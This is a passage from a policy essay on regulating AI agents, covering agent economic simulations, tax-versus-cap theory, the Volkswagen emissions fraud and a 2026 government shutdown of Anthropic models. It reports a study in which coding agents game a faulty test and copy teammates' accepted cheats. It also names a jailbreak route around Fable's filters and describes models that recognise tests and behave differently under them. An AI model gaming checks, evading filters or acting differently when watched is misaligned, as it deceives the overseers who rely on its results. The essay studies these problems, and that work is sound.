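Ownership may explain more of the result than the prompt does. If no agent owned more than one business, at least 662 of the 762 businesses had no owner who could change a price. The dozen or so repriced items would then come from at most 100 menus of about five items each, so 2% or more of the items on those menus were repriced. Human shopkeepers who change each price once a year would change about 4% in two weeks. The agents' prices may therefore have been only somewhat stickier than people's, but they still changed no more often when demand was twelve times as high.

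The length of the runs also matters. After two weeks, the agents' ranking by wealth was almost the same as at the start, with a correlation of 0.96. The correlation was 0.83 after 12 weeks and 0.75 in the only run that lasted 26. Wages might also have changed in longer runs. Regmi and colleagues planned 30 runs for each condition, each with a different random starting point, or *seed*, but completed nine, all in one town.

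About 97% of the agents' invitations to talk failed, mostly because the software limited how many conversations an agent could have at once. The agents received plain-language messages about this limit thousands of times but kept sending invitations at the same rate. This smaller finding is more worrying for anyone who wants to use incentives, because a tax on an activity does little if agents don't notice that the activity is no longer profitable.

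### A different model in the same town

Most runs used Qwen3.8-27B, and nine pairs of runs compared it with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Both are small models that anyone can download, and both are far weaker than the leading models. Regmi and colleagues compared eight outcomes, and changing the model moved each outcome in the same direction in all nine pairs. For any one outcome, that would happen by chance about once in 256 times.

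With gpt-oss-20b, median wealth was 23% lower and inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, was 6% higher. Increasing the number of tourists twelvefold had raised median wealth by only 3% and left inequality almost unchanged. The choice of model therefore affected both much more than demand for the town's goods did.

Part of the difference was probably due to competence. Economic actions such as purchases failed about twice as often with gpt-oss-20b, and a failed purchase is not a decision to save. None of the eight outcomes measured how wages responded to tourists, so the comparison cannot show that a different model would have passed on more of the money.

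Regmi and colleagues also ran the town with the agents' memory removed, so the agents could no longer write or search notes. No economic outcome changed detectably. The test had only six pairs of runs, and an effect would have counted as significant only if it went the same way in all six, so memory could still matter somewhat.

### Simulations that behave more like real economies

Other simulated economies have behaved in more familiar ways. *SimCity* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to play up to 1,000 households and their employers over 15 simulated years. Inflation tended to be higher when unemployment was low, and richer households spent a smaller share of their income on food. When the researchers suddenly halved the prices of seven goods, those prices gradually returned to their earlier level.

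Every firm in SimCity had to decide on prices and wages, among other things, each month, whereas an owner in Pokhara had to take the initiative. Some of the familiar patterns also came partly from the rules. Households had to spend a minimum amount on essentials, which by itself makes food a smaller share of income as income rises. The central bank set its interest rate by a formula, and the software blocked extreme decisions, such as multiplying a price by a thousand. Feng and colleagues did not fit the simulation to data from a real economy.

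Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on American spending surveys to simulate households in their *Economic World Model*. The simulated distribution of household spending overlapped with the real one by 95%. When the simulated government borrowed heavily in the early years, consumption rose by 0.7%, compared with 0.2% in a standard economic model of the same policy. Productive capital did not change in the simulation, but it fell by 1.5% in the standard model.

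Mi and colleagues set the wage with an equation, at the level where the supply of labour matches demand. Extra demand for workers therefore always raises wages, so the simulation cannot reproduce what happened in Pokhara, where that link failed. It may be useful for forecasting how a tax would affect people, but it cannot be used to test whether AI managers would raise anyone's pay.

Both simulations are meant to show what a person would do. In SimCity, the model receives a profile with an age, an education and a set of tastes, and plays that person. If it plays the part well, we learn something about people. A company's AI purchasing agent has a budget, a goal and an employer's instructions, but no rent to pay or retirement to save for. Its response to a tax depends on those instructions, so even a perfect imitation of a household can't show how the agent will respond.

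The imitations are also imperfect. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho et al., 2026) tested 13 language models on questions from six American household surveys. One question asked how much of a permanent 10% rise in income a household would spend or donate. Three leading models predicted 30–40%, while the median household answered 5%. The models also predicted that at least 94% of unemployed people would still be unemployed a month later, when only half were. A treasury that tested a stimulus payment on simulated households could badly misjudge its effect.

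### Buyers who take the first offer

In *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulation that Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built at Microsoft, agents traded on behalf of customers and businesses. The larger version had 100 agents for customers and 300 for businesses such as Mexican restaurants. A customer gained if the order contained everything requested at a good price, and lost the full amount paid if anything was missing.

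When the software showed each buyer's agent only the three best matches, the most successful models came close to the highest possible total gain. They did worse with ordinary keyword search. When the list grew from three businesses to a hundred, customers' gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

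The agents also usually accepted the first offer they received. Depending on the model, 60–100% of orders went to the first business to make an offer, and the third got almost none. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first was worth 10 to 30 times as much as answering late. This doesn't harm customers if all the offers are equally good, but a tax or subsidy that makes one seller cheaper affects only buyers who compare offers. If nine in ten orders go to whoever answers first, the price difference can redirect only the remaining tenth. Sellers would then gain more by spending money on faster replies than on lower prices.

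A marketplace could correct this without changing anyone's agent by holding all offers for a minute and showing them together. The models in the experiment are more than a year old, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a 2025 experiment with a mock online shop, the same products got very different market shares depending on which model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google did the shopping. A large platform that switched models could therefore shift customers from one manufacturer to another without any change in prices.

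The choice of model also affects how well each person does. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bargained over people's real belongings and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In a parallel experiment that participants did not know about, the company varied which model represented them, and people with the stronger model got better outcomes. If poorer households use cheaper agents, they may pay more for the same goods.

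### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work together can also learn from one another how to get round a rule. *Reward hacking* means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study how it spreads. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one test in each problem had a wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code that merely fooled the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

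When the agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% when they could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Vaid also told some lone agents that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Of these, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who were not told this and had no cheat to copy.

Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one of these cheats still cheated. In another experiment, Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a teammate's cheat and that the teammate had been penalized, which reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. One likely reason that cheating continued is that a rejected cheat still shows how to pass the test. Enforcement that publishes the details of each offence could likewise teach other agents the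 method.

Warnings worked much better when they came early. When an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the system had not yet judged the cheat, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it. An inspector who finds a loophole therefore has good reason to warn everyone before the first firm gets away with exploiting it.

In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network, and the share of agents who cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task. All the tasks involved programming, and most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. The experiments don't show whether pricing agents would copy a rival's way of avoiding a tax.

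The models differed greatly. When they could see one cheat that had been accepted, cheating rose from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another.

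### Changing the incentive or changing the model

The penalty in Vaid's experiment was a line of text about somebody else. The agents that read it had no money or job to lose, and the owners in Pokhara lost nothing by ignoring a full restaurant. An agent responds to a tax or a fine only as much as its training and instructions lead it to. But the company that uses the agent has to pay, and it can change those instructions.

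Suppose a delivery company's agent ignores a new tax of $1 on every van trip into the city centre. At the end of the quarter, a manager sees the bill and either tells the agent to combine trips or buys a different agent. The tax works, but only once the manager notices it. Neither the town nor the programming experiments included such a manager, so they provide little evidence about incentives aimed at the people who choose and instruct agents. Those incentives would weaken if companies stopped checking what their agents spend.

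Changing the models could work faster. Three products already dominate agent shopping, so updating them would affect most of what agents buy. A developer could train an agent to wait for several offers, and every user would have the improvement within days. But the evidence that models matter is much stronger than the evidence that anyone can predict how. An agent that compares offers more thoroughly may also be better at finding the seller who avoids the tax.

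A rule about models would also have to cover the instructions they receive, because a company could undo careful training with one innocent-looking sentence, like the one about visible tests. A regulator who tested Vaid's main model without other agents present would have seen 7% of agents cheat and might have approved it. The test has to include other agents and a record of their unpunished cheating. Such a test need not be expensive, since most of Vaid's experiments used only 84 agents per condition.

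Before a new model goes on sale, a regulator could similarly introduce a tax in a simulated town and check whether prices and purchases respond. Approving only the model with the best result would be risky, because any fault the test missed would then affect every buyer.

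## The American cap on sulphur dioxide and the Volkswagen fraud

A tax on what AI agents do works only if the agents or their owners respond to it, and simulations predict poorly whether they will. A government can instead limit the total by law and let firms decide how to stay under it. The United States did this in 1990 for sulphur dioxide, a gas from coal-burning power plants that causes acid rain. Nearly every plant complied, because instruments in the chimneys measured emissions all year round. American limits on car exhaust relied on a short laboratory test, and Volkswagen evaded them for seven years with software that detected the test.

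### How the programme worked

Congress wanted to cut yearly sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. As Schmalensee and Stavins explain in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2012), the programme began in 1995 with the 263 dirtiest generating units. From 2000 it covered about 3,200 units, nearly every fossil-fuel plant in the mainland United States. It limited their combined emissions to 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what they had emitted in 1980.

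The government gave the plants free allowances, each permitting one ton of sulphur dioxide. A plant could use an allowance, sell it or save it for a later year. If one plant can cut a ton for $100 and another for $400, the first can cut an extra ton and sell its spare allowance to the second for $250. Each is then $150 better off, and total emissions are unchanged.

Monitors in the chimney recorded the concentration of sulphur dioxide and the flow of exhaust, which together give the tons emitted. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checked each plant's account once a year. According to EPA's *Acid Rain Program Annual Reconciliation Fact Sheet*, the account had to hold at least one allowance for every ton. A plant that fell short owed $2,000 for each missing allowance and had to make up the shortfall from its next year's allowances, and officials did not have to prove intent or negotiate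 the penalty. Allowances cost $273 at the EPA's auction in 2004, so no plant could save money by breaking the limit.

### Emissions and costs

Power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, according to official figures cited by Schmalensee and Stavins, although the plants generated 25% more electricity from coal. Compliance was close to 100%.

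Emissions did not fall to 8.95 million tons until 2007, seven years after that limit took effect. This was legal because plants had cut more than required in the early years and saved the spare allowances. The programme therefore limited total emissions over many years, but not emissions in any single year. That did little harm with sulphur dioxide, but an authority that feared a sudden surge, for example in automated trading, would have to restrict the saving of allowances. By 2010 emissions had fallen to 5.1 million tons, though a stricter rule was also in force by then.

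The programme cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion a year, much less than analysts had forecast. Estimates of its savings compared with more prescriptive rules range from 15% to 90%, depending on the rule and the period.

The programme's low cost was partly luck. Congress had deregulated railway freight in 1976 and 1980, and the average rate for hauling coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. This western coal contains little sulphur, so emissions from the plants that bought it were already falling before the programme began. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early cuts to the railways and two-thirds to the programme. Of the first 263 units, 52% complied mainly by switching to low-sulphur coal or blending it with their usual supply, and only about 10% installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the exhaust. A law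 that required scrubbers everywhere might have prevented plants from using the cheaper method.

Congress did not have to foresee any of this. A tax on each ton of sulphur dioxide would have cut emissions by more than Congress intended if western coal was cheap, and by less if it was expensive. Under the cap, the price of coal mainly affected the cost of compliance. The Lucas critique therefore applies to forecasts of what a cap will cost, but not to whether firms will meet the cap.

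This holds only if the activity cannot move outside the cap. British banks escaped the corset by lending through other countries, but a power plant cannot move abroad, and power lines connect it to most of its customers.

### When to fix a quantity and when to set a price

A regulator who knew exactly what cuts would cost could get the same result from a cap or a tax. If she is unsure, she has to choose between the risk of a wrong total and the risk of a wrong cost. In 1974 Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, derived a rule for this choice. The expected advantage of a price over a quantity is

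*Δ* = *σ*² × (*C″* − |*B″*|)/(2*C″*²).

Here *C″* is how fast the cost of cutting another ton rises as firms cut more, and |*B″*| is how fast the benefit of another ton falls. *σ*² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost. Setting a price is better than setting a quantity if the cost of another ton rises faster than its benefit falls, and worse if it rises more slowly.

In a simple example, a regulator expects the best cut to be 5 million tons, where removing the last ton costs $500 and does $500 worth of good. Each further million tons raises the cost of removing the next ton by $100. After she has chosen a policy, costs turn out to be either $100 a ton higher than she expected or $100 lower, with equal probability. A cap produces a cut of 5 million tons in both cases. With a tax of $500 a ton, firms cut 4 million tons if costs are high and 6 million if they are low. The table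 shows how much each policy loses compared with the best possible cut when costs are high. The losses are the same when costs are low.

| | Benefit falls by $25 per million tons | Benefit falls by $400 per million tons |
|---|---|---|
| Best cut | 4.2 million tons | 4.8 million tons |
| Loss with the cap | $40 million | $10 million |
| Loss with the tax | $2.5 million | $160 million |

The tax is better by $37.5 million if the benefit falls slowly, and the cap is better by $150 million if it falls steeply. Weitzman's examples of a steep benefit include a river that becomes unfit for swimming at a certain level of pollution and a rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering airlines a price for each rescue flight would be efficient, but too few aircraft might turn up.

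The number of independent firms also matters. If a thousand firms' costs differ from the forecast for unrelated reasons, the errors mostly cancel out. The total then barely changes under a tax, so a tax works about as well as a cap with tradable permits. If all the firms' costs differ in the same way, they behave like one large firm, and the cap regains its $150 million advantage in the steep case. Companies that leave their decisions to the same few AI models are probably closer to the second situation.

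Weitzman noted that the choice between a tax and a cap would stop mattering if the regulator could adjust either one continually and firms responded at once. AI agents might respond that quickly, but legislatures usually set taxes and caps and take months or years to change them.

### A limit that the EPA could not change

The sulphur programme shows the harm this delay can do. The EPA could see from the daily price of an allowance how much it cost to cut another ton, but Congress had given the agency no power to adjust the cap in response. Congress had set the cap without credible estimates of the benefits of different limits, because none were available. It chose the level partly because costs seemed to rise steeply beyond it and partly to satisfy environmental groups.

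Later research put the benefits at $59–116 billion a year, which Schmalensee and Stavins estimate was more than fifty times the costs. A much lower cap would probably have been worthwhile, so the level of the cap mattered more than the choice between a cap and a tax.

In 2005 the EPA tried to tighten the limit by making plants in many eastern states hand over extra allowances for each ton they emitted. A federal court struck down this rule in July 2008 because the law did not allow unlimited trading between states. The price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 that day. New limits for individual states later removed most of the demand for allowances, and the price at the 2012 auction was 56 cents. EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report* (2023) still lists the programme among its rules for power plants, but other rules are now mainly responsible for limiting emissions.

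### A car that recognised its test

American regulators approve new cars using a laboratory test in which the car runs on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds. In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the American market. Supervisors realised that it could not meet a new limit on nitrogen oxides, which worsen asthma, and still attract enough buyers.

Volkswagen later admitted, in a plea agreement with the Justice Department, that its engineers wrote software to recognise the test's published speed pattern. The software ran the exhaust controls fully during a test and reduced them at other times. According to the agreement, some engineers objected. At a meeting in November 2006, a supervisor decided to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught.

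In 2012 exhaust parts began to fail, and the engineers suspected cars were staying in test mode too long on the road. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched only when they detected a test. They also made it check whether the steering wheel was turning, since nobody steers a car on rollers. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* says the company added this check to cars it had already sold, through an update it told customers would improve durability and emissions. Regulators who approve an AI agent face the same difficulty if its developer can change it afterwards.

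A small outside study exposed the fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, gave a team at West Virginia University about $69,000 for it, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The team fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on five routes in California (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). One car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. In the laboratory, the same two cars emitted about half the limit or less. Both were Volkswagens, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

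The third car stayed within the limit on most routes but emitted about ten times the limit on steep rural roads. Higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory were therefore not proof of fraud. Thompson and colleagues also cautioned against drawing general conclusions from three cars.

Regulators spent the next year and a half asking Volkswagen increasingly specific questions and running their own tests, while the company blamed technical faults. Volkswagen admitted the truth in September 2015, after the agencies demanded an explanation, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* counts about 590,000 cars. Those with the smaller engine emitted up to 40 times the limit, and those with the larger engine up to nine times.

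Volkswagen's American settlements and penalties came to about $20 billion, or $34,000 per car. They included a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, which a court approved in April 2017, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. v. Volkswagen*. Prosecutors also charged six executives and employees. Regulators were still approving repairs in July 2018, ten years after the first of these cars went on sale.

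The power plants obeyed their limit because exceeding it would almost certainly have led to a $2,000 fine. Volkswagen's supervisors risked far more, but they expected to escape detection. If AI agents and their owners also think they can avoid detection, higher fines will deter them less than better measurement will.

### Measurement that an agent cannot recognise

AI models may also be learning to recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, found increased signs of this in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It warned that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were therefore not substantial evidence about its alignment, according to the news site Transformer. Volkswagen needed engineers to write its cheating software and supervisors to approve it, but a model could learn in training to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

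After the fraud, the EPA began checking cars for software that recognises emissions tests. Volkswagen had to test its cars on the road with the same kind of portable instruments that had exposed the fraud. The monitors in power plants avoid this problem because they run all the time, so there is no separate test for software to recognise. The plants' owners operate the monitors, but an inspector can compare the readings with the amount of sulphur in the coal the plant bought.

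A regulator could measure AI agents similarly, using records that other companies already keep. A shopping agent might behave well whenever it suspects a simulation, but the payment company records every real purchase. The agent can still break rules, but it can't hide a purchase by behaving differently during an inspection. This works only if neither the agent nor any company with an interest in the result can edit the record.

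### What a government could cap

Sulphur dioxide was unusually easy to cap because it is a single gas, officials could count it in tons, and most of it came from known chimneys. "Human interests" can't be counted in a unit like tons, so a government would have to cap something narrower. The table lists some candidates.

| Quantity | Who could measure it | What a cap would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing by an AI-run trading fund | Its lenders and brokers | Many small funds that sell at the same time |
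| Orders an agent sends per second | The exchange | Slow decisions that do more damage |
| Spending by shopping agents | Payment companies | Agents that look like human customers |
| One model's share of a market | Firms that buy AI services | Different models that behave alike |
| Computing power | Suppliers of chips and electricity | What the computing is for |

Weitzman's rule helps choose among these. A fund's borrowing may do little harm up to a point and then threaten its lenders, which favours a cap. The harm from shopping agents probably grows more gradually, so a tax might be better if officials could identify the agents' purchases. Identifying them is getting harder, because most agent orders on Forter's network now go through ordinary checkout pages.

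Management decisions are the largest gap in the table, because no outside company records who made them. Weitzman described a comparable problem with open-pit mines, where inspectors can hardly measure how much pollution seeps into the ground but can easily check whether a mine has installed the required equipment. A government could similarly require a named person to sign off on every factory closure. An inspector could check for the signature but could not tell from it whether that person had thought about the decision.

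Regulators can measure the wrong thing accurately. In the 1970s the United States set limits on the concentration of sulphur dioxide in local air. Power companies responded by building more than 400 tall chimneys, many over 500 feet high. The air near the plants improved, but the gas travelled tens or hundreds of miles and came down as acid rain. Like Britain's money targets, this was an example of Goodhart's law, though no company had to falsify a reading. Regular measurements of lakes downwind, which no company had a reason to manipulate, could have revealed the problem.

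The 1990 cap was a better proxy than local air quality, partly by accident. Congress wanted to protect forests and lakes, but these recovered much more slowly than scientists had expected. More than 95% of the estimated benefits came from better human health, because sulphur dioxide forms fine particles that people breathe in. Most of the evidence of how harmful these particles are came after the law passed. However, the cap treated every ton alike, although a ton that drifts over a city harms more people than one that drifts out to sea.

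A limit meant to protect people's place in the economy could fail as the chimney rules did. Suppose a law required large firms to pay at least 40% of the value they add as wages. A firm that pays 25% could hire more people or raise its staff's pay. It could also reach 40% by putting its owners on the payroll and paying them salaries instead of dividends. Official statistics would show labour's share of income recovering, although nobody had gained a job or a pay rise. A survey of households' work and what they could afford would show no improvement, and the firm would have little reason or ability to influence the answers.

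## June 2026, when the US government took two AI models off the market

A cap leaves firms to decide how to comply. In June 2026 the US government acted more directly and barred foreign nationals from using two AI models that the American company Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. That took less than five hours, far less time than a change in interest rates or a lawsuit takes to work. But it was possible only because every user reached the models through servers that Anthropic and its partners controlled.

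### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software. This skill helps people who repair software as well as people who attack it. Anthropic released both versions on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Fable went to the public, with filters that block requests which might help with a cyberattack.

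Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a *jailbreak*, a way round the filters. According to Forrester's *Total Recall*, Fable refused to review code for security problems but complied when asked to fix the code. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about the jailbreak, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) reports that Bessent was leading the government's response to Mythos because AI-assisted attacks could threaten the financial system.

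Officials called Anthropic on Friday 12 June. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the officials asked it to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes and gave no details (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's side denies that the company refused to fix anything.

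Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The programmer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable a greeting once a minute. It received its last reply just before 9:58 p.m. and an error message a minute later.

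The government feared that attackers would use the jailbreak to reach Mythos's full abilities, and an official told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had done so. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a Chinese-linked group of already using it. Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the evidence for this suspicion was unclear.

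Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only routine security work. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

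### The terms of the return

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and the system passed these to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to future models that were a clear advance in areas relevant to national security, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for government tests.

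The company also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for rating jailbreaks. Their draft rates a jailbreak by how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires and how easily others could find it. In June, there was no agreed way to decide between Sacks's description of a cyber weapon and Anthropic's description of a minor finding.

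Critics suspected that the jailbreak was a pretext. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company wouldn't accept military contracts without exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation that a federal judge found unconstitutional, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. One critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that the model had seriously frightened officials and thought they were using the law against an opponent.

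Sacks denied any link with the Pentagon dispute. Officials did not restrict other models that could apparently find the same flaws, which supports the critics. But two weeks later they also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, so a grudge against one company can't explain everything they did. Amazon's warning alerted the government, and companies may test or report less if they suspect that such warnings will be used for political ends.

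### What users did

Developers send requests to hundreds of AI models through a service called OpenRouter. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) used OpenRouter's traffic data to see where Anthropic's customers went. The table shows the main results, with traffic in trillions of tokens (the pieces of text that models process). GLM is a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Week | All traffic | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's traffic | GLM's share |
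|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 | 0% |
| 9–15 June | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 | 0% |
| 16–22 June | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 | 4.7% |
| 23–29 June | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 | 6.7% |

The figures don't fully support the conclusion in *Quantitative Analysis* that GLM took much of Anthropic's business. Even in the last week of June, Anthropic handled over a fifth more traffic than in the week before Fable came out. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June at a tenth of Fable's price per token, and it would surely have won customers even without the government's action. The saving was smaller than the difference in price per token, because GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used 16,000.

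The daily figures show that some users can switch models within days. Traffic to an older model, GLM-5.1, rose from 50 billion tokens on Monday 15 June to 345 billion on Wednesday, and by Friday most of it had moved to GLM-5.2. These users were on OpenRouter, which is designed to make switching easy. A bank that has built one model into its systems would take much longer.

Developers first blamed the government and then Anthropic. When Fable returned, subscribers could spend only half their weekly allowance on it, and after a week they were to pay extra for any use. On 20 July, Anthropic dropped the extra charge for its more expensive plans. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, Willison (2026) attributes that decision to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the original limits to a shortage of computing power. The price changes are therefore weak evidence of how much the shutdown harmed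 anyone.

Forrester, a research firm that advises businesses, thought it unlikely that many companies had suffered much, because few had built a three-day-old model into their products. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned that companies whose software switches automatically to the newest model could have come to depend on Fable without deciding to. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals had also been using it.

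### How the cost grows with dependence

Suppose an AI agent does work worth *V* dollars a day for a wholesaler. If the government withdraws its model, a fraction *f* of the work can move to a substitute, which does it slightly worse and loses a fraction *g* of its value. The wholesaler then loses

*V* × [(1 − *f*) + *fg*]

a day. Take *V* = $10,000 and *g* = 0.1. If 95% of the work can move to another model, the wholesaler loses $1,450 a day, or about $26,000 over 18 days. If the order covers every capable model and the staff can do only a fifth of the work by hand, it loses $8,200 a day, or about $148,000.

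In June, *f* was high for nearly everyone because Opus 4.8 and its competitors stayed available. Drift would not be limited to one product, so a government worried about it would have to restrict many models at once, which would remove the substitutes. Dependence also lowers *f* over time, because the wholesaler's buyers find other jobs and nobody trains to replace them.

A government may then hesitate to use the power at all. In 1992 traders guessed correctly that Britain would not raise mortgage costs far enough to save the pound, and AI companies could similarly guess that a government would not order a shutdown that would empty supermarket shelves. Even in June both sides wanted a quick settlement. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry.

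Still, the threat does matter to the owners of AI systems. Anthropic warns investors in its share prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Even if a fine doesn't change how a model behaves, a company about to sell shares to the public has a strong reason to avoid a second shutdown.

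### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce acted under export control law, which lets it notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that the company now needs a licence to export a particular item. These letters take effect at once, without public consultation. Commerce had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Export rules are difficult to apply to Fable because its *weights* stayed on the servers. These are the billions of numbers that make up the model, and anyone who had them and enough computing power could run a copy. A user in Paris only sent a question and received an answer. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to cover remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

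The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's likely reply that access may eventually give away the technology. A foreign laboratory can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own on the answers, which is called *distillation*. But people can also, with much effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version computers run, and the rules don't treat showing a foreigner that version as an export. The essay also points out that Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from countries such as China and Russia, yet applied the order to Britons and Canadians as well.

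Rozenshtein found the order more plausible because some answers, such as instructions for building tools for cyberattacks, might themselves count as controlled technology. On that theory Commerce could forbid those answers, but it could justify banning the whole model only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, and whether they worked was in dispute. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. An order that works this quickly can achieve its purpose before a judge has considered whether it is legal.

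### A voluntary review and a real licence

Ten days before the shutdown, Trump had set up a gentler procedure in an executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". If they do, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any wider release, and together they choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The order expressly rules out reading it as a basis for mandatory licensing.

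Officials had 60 days to design this process, so it did not yet exist when Commerce acted on 12 June. An official later told Axios that any future model more capable than Mythos would have to go through the government before release. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It did so at the government's request and said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad release on 8 July.

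Critics from different political camps call this licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the executive order created involuntary preapproval in practice. The left-leaning Center for American Progress largely agrees in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and reports that the government completed its framework in August but refused to publish it.

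Anthropic's models literally needed a licence from the Commerce Department. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick told the company that a licence "will no longer be required" for certain customers (quoted in Reddie (2026), *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The requirement was based on a statute, though perhaps one that did not fit the case. OpenAI received only a request, which it could legally refuse, but it had just watched the government block the models of a competitor that officials accused of refusing. For the twelve days until the approval, the request worked much like a licence requirement, but with no published standard or right of appeal.

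The critics object more to the procedure than to the power. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review, and Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* warns that large developers may welcome informal control if they help choose the trusted partners, because smaller competitors would then have to seek their favour as well as the government's.

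The government would also need people who can judge a jailbreak, but the Brennan Center notes that the administration has cut the federal cybersecurity agency's staff by a third. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approval process "almost vibes-based."

### Models that nobody can recall

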